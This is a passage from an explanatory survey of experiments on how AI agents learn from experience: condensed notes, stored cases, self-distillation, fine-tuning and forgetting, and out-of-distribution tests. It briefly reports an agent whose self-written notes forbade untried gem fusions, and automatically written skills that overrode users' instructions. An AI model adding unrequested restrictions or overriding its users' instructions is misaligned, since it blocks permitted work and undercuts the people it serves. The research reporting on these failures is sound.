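Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini. Averaged over the three models, the full record improved scores the most (by 11.4 points, against 10.0 for Reflexion), but Reflexion had the highest peak (60.0 against 57.6). The games therefore provide little evidence that condensing experience works better than keeping the full record, but they don't show that condensing is generally harmful. Condensing can also save a lot of money. Li and colleagues estimate that an attempt with Opus 5 cost $3.09 using the full record and $0.79 using Reflexion, which did at least as well.

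Both stronger models did better still in OpenCode, where they could decide when to review earlier feedback or run a calculation. Kimi K3 peaked at 68.5 and Opus 5 at 74.5. But GPT-5 Mini peaked at only 34.0 in OpenCode, compared with 48.7 in the simpler set-up with no memory between attempts, so a weak model may need the fixed procedure.

Condensing can go wrong, as it did in the gem-making game *GemForge*. Players can fuse some gems into more valuable ones. An Opus 5 agent using EvoTest tried one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. By the fifth attempt its prompt forbade any fusion of second- or third-tier gems. That ruled out pairs it had never tried, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791.

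Such a rule is hard to correct, because an agent that obeys it never collects the evidence against it. With the unedited record, the agent could have seen that it had tried only one pair. But a record doesn't guarantee caution. The Opus 5 agent that gave up on high-grade gems in OpenCode made much the same mistake, although it probably still had the history of its earlier attempts. Li and colleagues warn that the case doesn't prove that condensing caused the overall difference in scores.

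### How good experience turns into bad notes

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, more directly tested the effect of condensing by making sure that the experience was good. They gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 grid puzzles that it had already solved without any memory. The model went through the set ten times, updating its notes after each puzzle. With these notes in its context, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead condensed all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle.

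The fall from 100% to 53% probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, perhaps sometimes by luck. In a larger test, they ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 58.5% of them without notes, 55.1% with notes from one round, and 38.5% with notes from ten rounds. That is still a loss of 20 points, even though the notes came from correct solutions to the same puzzles.

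Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested which part of the process caused the damage by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes.

| What the model does after each puzzle | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adds, deletes and rewrites notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
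| Keeps the solutions themselves | 76.6% |

The paper calls rewriting the most damaging single step, but these figures don't quite support that. When the model could only add notes, accuracy rose by 7 points. When it also couldn't see its old notes, accuracy rose by another 20 points. A mistaken lesson seems to do much of its harm by influencing the lessons the model writes next.

The notes had several faults. The model merged lessons from different types of puzzle and left out when each lesson applied. When it saw the same few puzzles repeatedly, its notes fitted those puzzles but failed on simple variations. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one saved workflow made the agent keep clicking to the next page instead of buying the product, and the agent did better after the researchers deleted that workflow.

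Sorting experience before condensing it may prevent some of these faults. Zhang, Lin and colleagues got better notes when the model handled one type of task at a time. In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) build a system that groups records of tasks with similar procedures before extracting skills from them. They report less forgetting and better transfer to other tasks.

Newer models that manage their own notes have the same problem, although the evidence is less clear. In a 400-step test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, so its notes were still useful at the end. Two other models each fell 22 points from their peaks and finished at or below their scores without memory. Some decline is expected after a peak, since it is the highest of many noisy scores, but a 22-point fall is hard to explain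 that way.

A single average over a run can hide such a decline. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) proposes retesting earlier tasks with later versions of the memory:

backward transfer after *t* updates = average of (score on an earlier task with the memory *t* updates later − score on it with the memory from just after that task)

Suppose the wholesaler's agent scores 0.87 on question 5 with the notes it had just after answering that question, and 0.60 with the notes it had twenty questions later. Its backward transfer on question 5 is −0.27, even if its scores on new questions are still rising.

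Saved skills can also fail in ways that ordinary notes don't. The review of earlier work in *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) mentions automatically written skills that contained faulty code, overrode the user's instructions or relied on assumptions that didn't hold in later tasks. For example, a finished query for overdue debts would rely on an outdated name if the wholesaler renamed a column it uses.

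### Copying earlier cases, including the wrong ones

A system that stores whole cases avoids errors introduced by summarizing, but it can still spread mistakes in the cases themselves. Xiong and colleagues found that when a new request closely resembled a stored one, the agent tended to produce output very similar to the stored output. This is useful if the earlier work was right, but if it was wrong, the agent repeats the error and the system stores the new result, which the agent can then copy in later tasks.

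The experiments covered three agents and mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. One agent answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a computer network. Each started with 100 or 180 cases. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent got right under different rules for adding new cases.

| New cases that the system stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
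|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that agree with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing new. Full-history agents have done well, but their set-up is different. Here, each stored pair contained the request and the agent's work but not whether the work was right, and the agent saw at most four pairs at a time. A full-history agent in Li and colleagues' games also sees how each attempt turned out, so it can treat a failure as a warning. Newer models may also be less inclined to copy past work.

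Another weakness of retrieval is that useful entries become harder to find as the store grows. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that external memory therefore moves the conflict between stability and plasticity from the weights to the search for relevant notes, rather than removing it. *REM* (2026), which is about coding agents, adds that the value of a memory depends on what the agent is doing when it receives it. An account of how to find a bug may help an agent that is stuck but distract one that has already found the bug.

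### Results in favour of condensing

ACE reports much better results than most of the papers above. Its tests used AppWorld, a simulated set of applications such as email and file storage, which an agent operates by writing code. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the average score rose from 42.4% to 56.1% when the agent built its playbook as it went along, and to 59.5% when it had first practised on training tasks. The agent had no access to the correct answers and learned from signals such as whether its code ran. In a separate test with training tasks and their answers, an agent using ACE's condensed experience reached 59.4%, well above the 46.0% reached by an agent given something closer to the plain record, with as many worked examples as fitted in its context.

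IBM claims a rise of 8.9 points on AppWorld for its own memory system, ALTK-Evolve. Like ACE's results, this is the developer's own figure.

ACE adds or changes one playbook entry at a time, partly so that it can't lose the whole playbook in a rewrite. An older system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, has the model rewrite its whole memory after each task. In one run, Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw that memory shrink from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model scored with no memory.

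Independent tests of ACE have given mixed results. On *Continual Learning Bench* it gained less than half as much as the full history did. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried it on AppWorld with several models. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it completed 74% of tasks, against 68% without memory and 70% for the best of six ways of showing the agent its old logs. With GPT-5.4-mini it completed 52%, the same as without memory, while an agent shown the complete logs completed 59%. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, showing the complete logs beat ACE by 11 to 21 points with all three models tested. Chores such as putting a clean cup on a table may be so alike that an agent can follow an old log.

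### When condensing helps

Condensing is easiest to justify when the history is too long to fit in the context, as it would be after six months of work. In most of these experiments, all or most of the record fitted. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that keeping raw cases can't be a permanent solution. But a system can save space by deleting cases instead of summarising them. Xiong and colleagues deleted cases that the agent rarely used or that had led to poor results. For the hospital agent, this cut the memory from 1,012 cases to 248, and accuracy rose slightly, from 38.9% to 42.9%.

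That worked because the system could check each result against the known answer. When a language model judged the results instead, deleting cases by their past results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the system threw out good cases. ACE also depends on reliable feedback. In a test of labelling items in financial reports, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when it had access to the correct labels, but lowered it to 67.3% when it didn't. An agent can detect a mistake when its code crashes, but it gets no such signal when it mislabels an item in a report, or in a good deal of other office work.

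Keeping the original evidence also helps. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues let agents keep, delete or condense each solved puzzle, the agents mostly kept them, and usually did better than agents that had to condense everything. Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the attempts it came from, so that an agent could look up why it had stopped fusing gems.

In KEEL, a system that Fan and colleagues developed at Microsoft, every claim in a saved skill cites the automatic checks that support it and the actions the agent took. A claim that later succeeds in another task becomes confirmed. If a later check contradicts a claim, KEEL hides it from the agent but keeps it on file, and a corrected version enters as a new claim. KEEL stores lessons from failures separately.

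Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on 166 tasks in 20 series of related work. With Claude Opus 4.6, the pass rate rose from 44.0% without memory to 65.7% with KEEL, while a simpler method of saving skills reached 53.6%. KEEL had no advantage over the simpler method on the first task of each series, when neither had any experience to use, but it was ahead from the second task onwards. Lessons from failures mattered more than skills, as the agent passed 63.9% of tasks with lessons alone and 59.0% with skills alone.

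These are again the developer's figures, and the comparison didn't include a full-history agent. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the 4.2-point gain with GPT-5.4, which amounts to seven tasks, could easily be chance. KEEL cost about four times as much per task with Opus 4.6, and with the smaller Haiku 4.5 the pass rate fell from 37.3% to 28.9%. Fan and colleagues suspect that Haiku was worse at using the extra material, and perhaps also at working out what the checks had shown. Letting Opus write the notes for Haiku would help separate the two explanations.

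Finally, an agent must be able to revise its notes, and their form affects how easily it can. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which the controls reverse from one level to the next. Three Opus 5 agents worked out the direction on level 4 and wrongly assumed it would hold on level 5. One corrected the value in its program, kept the new value for level 6, and was wrong again. The other two changed their programs to take the direction as an input, and on level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few moves. Yet all three agents' notes still recorded the direction as a fact under each level's heading. It would have been more useful to note that the direction can change and is quick to test.

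## Experiments on updating the weights after release

Notes and saved skills don't change a model's weights. A developer has to train the model further to put experience into the weights, and Patel thinks agents will need this training to learn skills that no notes can teach. Researchers have mostly tested it on small open models, because outsiders can't change the weights of the leading commercial ones. Few of the tests involve an agent at work.

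### Why training on a transcript works badly

The simplest approach is to treat the record of a job as more training text. The model predicts every token of the record in turn, and training lowers the loss, a number that measures how poor the predictions were:

loss = −Σₜ log πθ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here πθ is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to token yₜ given the preceding tokens. Every token counts equally, useful or not. The tile wholesaler's agent needed eleven queries to answer question 1, and only the last was right. Training on that record would make the model better at predicting lists of table names and more likely to repeat the ten failed queries.

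Even when a text is clean, a model learns little from being trained on it. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on short passages and then asked it questions without showing it the passages. Accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it couldn't have known about. The model then got 9% of answers fully right, compared with 80% after training on questions and answers about the articles. The model seems to need practice at using a fact as well as exposure to it.

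A model trained on an expert's answers learns to continue from the expert's steps, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It can also lose useful behaviors. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, on medical answers that left out the reasoning. Its responses became 29% shorter, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%.

### How new training erases old abilities

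A model has no separate set of weights for each thing it can do. Many of the weights that help it query the wholesaler's database also help it with other databases, or with ordinary grammar. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the new task. For a small step, the effect on an old task is roughly:

change in old loss ≈ −η × (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Each ∇L is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast that task's loss would rise if the weight increased. The dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If the same changes help both tasks, the sum is positive and the old loss falls too, but if the tasks need opposite changes, the sum is negative and the old loss rises. Training before release mixes many tasks, so later steps reverse much of this rise. When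 the model trains only on the new task, no later steps train it on the old one, so the rise builds up.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, measured how much a model can forget when it learns new facts. They taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, and tested it on a separate set of questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when training changed all the weights, and by 71% when training changed only a small set of added weights, a method known as LoRA.

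This was a harsh test, because each step used dozens of rewordings of a single fact, and the model wasn't good at the other questions to begin with. Smaller steps reduce forgetting, but the model also learns less. In one series of runs that changed all the weights, going from a low learning rate to a much higher one raised the score on the new facts from 0.36 to 0.65 but lowered the score on the other questions from 0.14 to 0.01.

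Larger models also forget. When Shenfeld and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions, the model's average score on six general tests fell from 65.5 to 53.4. Its score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 35.3, but its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose slightly.

### How self-distillation works

In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher's context includes the experience, c, such as a set of notes or an error message, while the student's contains only the task, x. Only the student writes an answer, y. At each token of y, the teacher and student each give a probability to every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

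Shenfeld and colleagues write the loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and equals zero only when they match:

loss = average over the student's answers of log [πθ(y | x) ÷ π(y | x, c)]

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The loss therefore splits into one comparison for each token. At position t, with v standing for each possible next token, it is:

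loss at t = Σᵥ πθ(v | x, y₍before t₎) × log [πθ(v | x, y₍before t₎) ÷ π(v | x, c, y₍before t₎)]

Training changes the student's side and treats the teacher's as fixed.

Suppose someone at the wholesaler asks for the total value of branch orders in pounds. The teacher has a note that "btr" holds these amounts in pence. Suppose also that the answer is only two tokens long and each token has two options.

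| Position | Possible token | Student, without the note | Teacher, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SUM(btr) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| First | COUNT(btr) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Second | stop here | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Second | /100 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The student writes "SUM(btr)" and stops, so its total is a hundred times too large. The loss at each token, using natural logarithms, is:

first token: 0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.95) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.02

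second token: 0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.20) + 0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 1.15

Training mostly changes what the student does at the point where it should have divided by 100, and hardly changes what it already did well. Ordinary training on the same transcript would have made the student more likely to stop at that point again.

The method is also a form of reinforcement learning, although nobody has to supply a reward. Suppose that training should raise some reward r without moving the model far from its current state, πₖ. If β sets how strongly training holds the model back, the best new model is:

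π*(y | x) ∝ πₖ(y | x) × exp(r ÷ β)

Solving this for the reward gives r = β × [log π*(y | x) − log πₖ(y | x)], plus a constant. Nobody knows π*, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume the teacher is close to it. The reward for each token is then the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. In the example, the reward is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.90) = −1.50 for stopping early and ln(0.80 ÷ 0.10) = +2.08 for "/100".

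To check this assumption, they gave Qwen2.5-7B tasks that required choosing the right software tool. It solved 42% of them without help and 100% when acting as the teacher. The teacher's probabilities also differed from the original model's by about half as much as those of a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning, which may explain why self-distillation causes less forgetting.

### What self-distillation has achieved

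Shenfeld and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B three skills separately. Its average on the six general tests was 65.5 before training.

| Skill | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation | General tests, ordinary | General tests, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Choosing software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
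| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

When one model learned all three skills in turn, self-distillation kept the earlier skills largely intact. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because the student model has to generate new answers during training.

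These results are impressive, but a job rarely offers such good teaching material. For every practice question, the teacher saw an expert's answer to it, which also makes the teacher's 100% score on the tool tasks less surprising. The medical training used about 20,000 such examples. The wholesaler's agent might have notes and documents, but it wouldn't have expert answers to the questions the wholesaler's staff ask. Having the answers helped in the experiment with the disaster articles, where the student got 89% of answers fully right when its teacher saw both the article and the correct answer, but 75% when the teacher saw only the article.

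Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, came closer to learning from experience. The student, Qwen3-8B, attempted programming problems, and the teacher then received the error messages and failed tests, along with another of the student's attempts at the same problem if one had succeeded. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a standard form of reinforcement learning that uses only pass or fail. Self-distillation reached 41.2% with a quarter as many attempts. The model's average on tests of other abilities fell only from 43.5 to 42.4.

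The model appears to have practised on the same 131 programming problems it was later scored on, with half of the checks for each problem held back, so the result is weak evidence that it would do better on new problems. Hübotter and colleagues used separate practice and test questions for science and tool use, where the advantage was smaller, at 70.2% against 66.6%.

### The teacher has to learn first

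If the experience doesn't change the teacher's probabilities, they match the student's on every token, so the loss is zero and the weights don't change. Self-distillation can therefore train a lesson into the weights only if the model can already learn something from the experience in context.

Results from models of different sizes fit this. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion weights and by seven with 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues also found that larger models benefited more, and that with one small model self-distillation did worse than standard reinforcement learning. Larger models are generally better at learning in context, so they make better teachers.

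A teacher can also pass on a false lesson. If the teacher's context had included the *GemForge* agent's false rule against fusing gems, the student would have learned that rule in training. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because a model that can't understand an explanation of the kiln notation would teach it poorly.

This limit is less strict than it sounds, however, because the teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the task. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on individual programming problems that it almost never solved. At the start, the teacher succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts on nearly every problem, and never succeeded on 78% of them. But it could recognise some of the tokens that had led to an error. As training corrected these, both student and teacher improved, and the student eventually solved many of the problems. On the larger set of programming problems,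 the student ended up better than its teacher had been at the start. So a model may be able to learn a difficult skill through many small corrections, even if it couldn't learn that skill in context from any single piece of feedback.

Long tasks cause another problem. As a mid-2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast points out, everything after the student's first serious mistake follows from that mistake, so the teacher judges steps it would never have reached itself. One proposed remedy is for the teacher to rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards.

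### Other ways to change the weights

Lin and colleagues reduce forgetting by limiting which weights can change. They replace one layer of the model with a memory of a million slots, and each token uses only a few of them. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that matter much more for this fact than for ordinary text. A formula borrowed from document search picks them out:

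score = slot's share of current use × log [ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

Suppose there are 1,000 batches of background text. A slot that accounts for 2% of current use but appears in every batch scores zero, because ln(1,001 ÷ 1,001) is zero. It is probably used for something general, such as grammar. A slot that accounts for 1% of current use but appears in only nine batches scores 0.01 × ln(1,001 ÷ 10), or about 0.046, so training is more likely to change it. The model learned the new facts at least as well with this method as when training changed all the weights, and its score on other questions fell by 11% instead of 89%.

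The changes persist across tasks until later training overwrites the same memory slots. The original method needs a model built with this kind of memory, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds it to existing models and also reports very little forgetting. Both papers mainly test whether models learn facts, which an agent could look up in a file instead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to extend the method to skills such as coding.

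Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study material by listing what follows from a passage, then trained the model on that list. This raised accuracy on questions about a single passage to 39.7%, from 33.5% after training on the passage alone. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for lists that led to better answers after training. Accuracy reached 47.0%, about the same as after training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

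The new weights persist here too, but the model gradually forgets earlier passages as it learns from new ones. Computing the reward for each list is also slow, because the system has to train and test a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Someone also has to supply test questions with known answers.

In end-to-end test-time training, the model updates some of its weights while it reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. To retain something of the earlier text, the model takes a training step after every thousand tokens:

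Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × average gradient of the prediction loss over batch i

The updates change only part of the last quarter of the network, and an additional fixed part helps protect what the model learned before. The original training prepares the model for these updates by simulating them on each training text and optimizing the starting weights to give good predictions after the updates, rather than without them.

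With 3 billion weights and a context of 128,000 tokens, the model predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. Its working memory stays the same size however much it reads, which avoids the growing cache in Patel's argument, but it loses exact details. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the ordinary transformer found it 99% of the time and the new model 6%. An agent built this way might get a good general sense of the wholesaler's business and still forget what "kz" means. The updates also don't persist across tasks, because the changed layers return to their starting values when a new document begins.

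*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) starts from written instructions and only three example questions. A model splits the instructions into separate rules, picks a few that go together, and writes a new question to which they apply. It then checks every rule against the question and answers with only the relevant ones in its context. Training teaches it to give the same answer with no rules in its context. In one test, the model had to price baskets of goods using 30 discount rules written for an invented shop. With up to 16,000 generated questions, Qwen3-8B roughly matched or beat the same model with the rules in its context.

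This change persists across sessions. It also partly answers Patel's point that training needs far more data than one workplace produces, because the model generates most of the data itself. However, someone has to write the rules first. For the wholesaler, *SIEVE* could train a good set of notes into the agent's weights, but the agent would still have to work out what to put in them.

### Whether changed weights do better than context

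Patel's view implies that training the weights eventually works better than keeping text in the context. The closest thing to a direct test is Hübotter and colleagues' work on single programming problems, in which they gave Qwen3-8B up to 2,750 attempts at each of nine very hard problems. The model succeeded in 53.2% of runs when it was trained on the feedback after each batch of attempts, 35.6% when the feedback was kept in its context, and 41.5% when it tried again with no memory.

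This modestly supports Patel. The small model did worse with feedback in its context than with no feedback, so it was probably poor at learning in context, and a stronger model might have done better. The context also filled up after about a thousand attempts, and the system then started discarding the oldest feedback. The experiment covered only nine problems, and an employer would rarely want an agent to try one problem 2,750 times. It also didn't check whether training on one problem helped with the next.

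Training facts into the weights has no clear advantage over putting them in the context. After self-distillation, Shenfeld and colleagues' model got 89% of answers about the disasters fully right, while the model without this training got 91% when it had the relevant article in its context. In practice, a search might fetch the wrong article, which would favour training, but an article is also much easier to correct than the weights.

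None of these experiments compared a note-keeping agent with a weight-updating agent on the same long sequence of work. Hübotter and colleagues list tests with agents as a next step.

### What companies have shipped

Cursor's Tab and Composer are the main examples of commercial models that keep learning after release, and both learn from all their users together.

Pooling the data makes this practical. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, ten million times as many as the wholesaler's staff make in a month. One person's decision to accept an edit is weak evidence of whether it was good, but the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. With ten million times as many examples, the error is about 3,000 times smaller.

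The updates last across sessions, but every user gets the same ones. They could teach a model that programmers dislike long comments, but not that one wholesaler records its branch orders in pence. The versions of Composer that Cursor is exploring for particular organisations would come much closer to learning on the job.

### Obstacles to separate weights for each customer

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of storage and computation required. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB, so copies for a thousand customers would need 14 TB, and commercial models are usually much larger. Separate copies would also run inefficiently for small customers. LoRA would avoid much of this overhead, but the *SIEVE* experiments worked less well with it, and it still caused severe forgetting in Lin and colleagues' test. The best results from self-distillation came from training all the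 weights.

Sparse memory might be a better compromise. Lin and colleagues changed at most 500 slots for each fact, and each slot holds 1,024 numbers. At two bytes per number, a fact would need at most about 1 MB, and a thousand facts at most about 1 GB. A company could store these changes for each customer and share the rest of the model, but it would still need an efficient way to run many customers' versions at once.

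Separate weights would help keep one customer's information out of another's answers, but data is harder to delete from weights than from notes. If one of the wholesaler's own customers asked it to erase their data, someone could search the notes and remove the relevant lines. With weights, the safest method would be to restore a version from before the model saw the data and repeat all the later training without it.

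Poor feedback is also more dangerous when there is little feedback overall. A user may accept a wrong total because it looks plausible, and the wholesaler doesn't have millions of other users whose feedback could outweigh that mistake. Hübotter and colleagues warn that their method may fail when feedback is misleading. Errors can also compound, because the student's weights help form the next teacher. When the researchers used the latest student directly as the teacher, training eventually broke down, and accuracy never rose above 36.1%. A teacher based on a slow average of the student's weights reached 49.3%.

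Finally, retesting after each update would have to cover safety and many separate abilities, because even a good method can cause damage that barely shows in an average. After self-distillation on chemistry questions, Qwen2.5-7B's average on the general tests fell by only one point, but its score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8. A company that updated a separate model for each of a thousand customers every night would have to retest every one of them by morning.

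## Tests of performance away from the training data

Researchers can measure what agents gain from experience by comparing their scores with and without it. Testing whether agents are competent mainly on tasks similar to their training data is harder, because nobody outside the company that built a commercial model can look up what it was trained on.

### When "out of distribution" explains nothing

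Suppose the tile wholesaler's agent writes good SQL but fails at the kiln notation. The explanation that the notation lies outside its training distribution is circular if the failure is the only evidence for it. Had the agent succeeded, someone reasoning the same way could have concluded that its training must have included something similar, so no result could count against the explanation.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is a set of programming problems in rare languages. Sharma and Chopra accept that they can't inspect the training data of commercial models, so they argue that any claim of unfamiliarity must rest on something the public can observe, such as how much code in a language exists online. This evidence doesn't depend on the models' scores.

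Researchers have three main ways to get such evidence. In a transfer test, they do the last stage of training themselves, so they know which domains it covered, and then test the model on other domains. In a paired test, they compare two versions of a task that are about equally hard, but one is much rarer in public text. They can also test a model on material that people wrote after its training ended.

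Each method has a weakness. Transfer tests need a model whose weights outsiders can change, which usually means a small one. In paired tests, it is hard to make the two versions equally difficult. Tests on new material rule out memorised answers, but the training data may still cover the field thoroughly.

### Training on one domain and testing on others

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer test with four simulated domains. WebShop is the online shop and ALFWorld is the household simulation from the memory experiments. SciWorld has chores like ALFWorld's, but in a laboratory, with more tools and longer procedures. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box across a grid to a target without getting it stuck.

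The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. It almost never succeeded in SciWorld at first, so they began by training it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld, mixed with its own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld. They then used reinforcement learning on one domain at a time for 150 steps, repeated each run three times, and tested the result on all four domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed.

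| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Training raised success in the same domain by an average of 36 points. Success fell in all twelve combinations where the training and test domains differed, by an average of about 4 points. That loss is small in absolute terms, but some starting rates were low, and training on ALFWorld cut success in SciWorld almost in half.

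This last result is odd because SciWorld is the domain most like ALFWorld, yet training on box puzzles or shopping did less damage there. So a person's impression that two tasks are alike is a poor guide to whether skill will carry over, which makes it hard to say how "near" a job is to the training data.

Liu and colleagues suggest that two other properties matter more: how much information the agent has to read at each step and how long a plan it has to carry out. Sokoban and SciWorld, the two training domains that least harmed performance in other domains, are fairly high on both. Many other properties could also distinguish these two domains from the other two, and the researchers call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

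To test the idea about information directly, the researchers added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in half of its training attempts. After WebShop training with these distractions, the model completed 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 17.0% without them. Improvements elsewhere were mostly smaller. The distractions limited the loss from reinforcement learning, but in eight of the nine combinations with the warmed-up model, success stayed below its level before that training. One of the suggested distractions was a screen showing a WebShop page, which would also have made WebShop slightly more familiar to a model trained elsewhere.

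Letting the model reason step by step made a bigger difference. Without the warm-up, ALFWorld training brought success there to 73.0% with reasoning and 77.0% without it. But the model that reasoned still completed 15.2% of WebShop tasks, while the other lost nearly all its skill at shopping and completed only 0.8%.

The warm-up protected performance in the domains it covered, but it seems to have made performance on Sokoban, which it didn't cover, more vulnerable to later training. After WebShop training, success at Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0% in the warmed-up model but stayed at about 12.5% in a model without the warm-up.

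These results show fairly clearly that reinforcement learning in one narrow domain doesn't create general skill, at least in a small model. They provide much less evidence about the approach of the leading companies, which train far larger models on many environments together. The companies hope this breadth will produce skills that training in a single domain can't, and an experiment with one domain at a time doesn't test that.

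### The same problem in common and rare languages

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked models, including leading commercial ones, to solve each problem in both common languages and five very rare ones. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can read in any direction. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Shakespeare programs read like plays, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions.

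The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the documentation in its context and up to five attempts with feedback. Showing the models three solved examples raised their scores by an average of only 0.8 points.

That looks like a gap of 89 points due to unfamiliarity, but the two versions aren't equally hard. People designed these languages to be awkward, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, and a person who had never programmed would also learn Python faster. To isolate familiarity, one would have to subtract the gap for beginners:

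familiarity effect = (model's score on common version − model's score on rare version) − (beginners' score on common version − beginners' score on rare version)

In a hypothetical example, beginners solve 70% of the problems after a week of Python and 20% after a week of Befunge-98. Their gap is 50 points, so only 39 points of the model's 89-point gap would come from familiarity.

Sharma and Chopra's review of earlier work mentions a more closely matched pair of tests. GSM8k is a well-known set of school mathematics problems, and GSM1k is a newer set of the same kind. Some models scored up to 8% worse on GSM1k. This comparison controls difficulty much better, but it moves a much shorter distance from the training data, since the new problems are still school mathematics.

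The review also mentions an experiment with rare languages derived from Python. In one of them, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, a gain of 14.1 points, compared with 0.8 points in Sharma and Chopra's own test. This is consistent with Byrnes's argument that a model learns from its context when it already has most of the concepts, but learns very little from it otherwise.

### What happened when the agents got tools

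Three months later, the picture had changed a great deal. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to agents that could edit files and run programs as often as they liked. The agents worked through all 80 problems in one session and could submit each solution up to three times. After a submission they learned only how many hidden tests it had passed. The table compares results for GPT-5.4, with the number of public code repositories for each language as a rough guide to its rarity. (Python has about 685,000.)

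| Language | Public repositories | Best score in the first study | Score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

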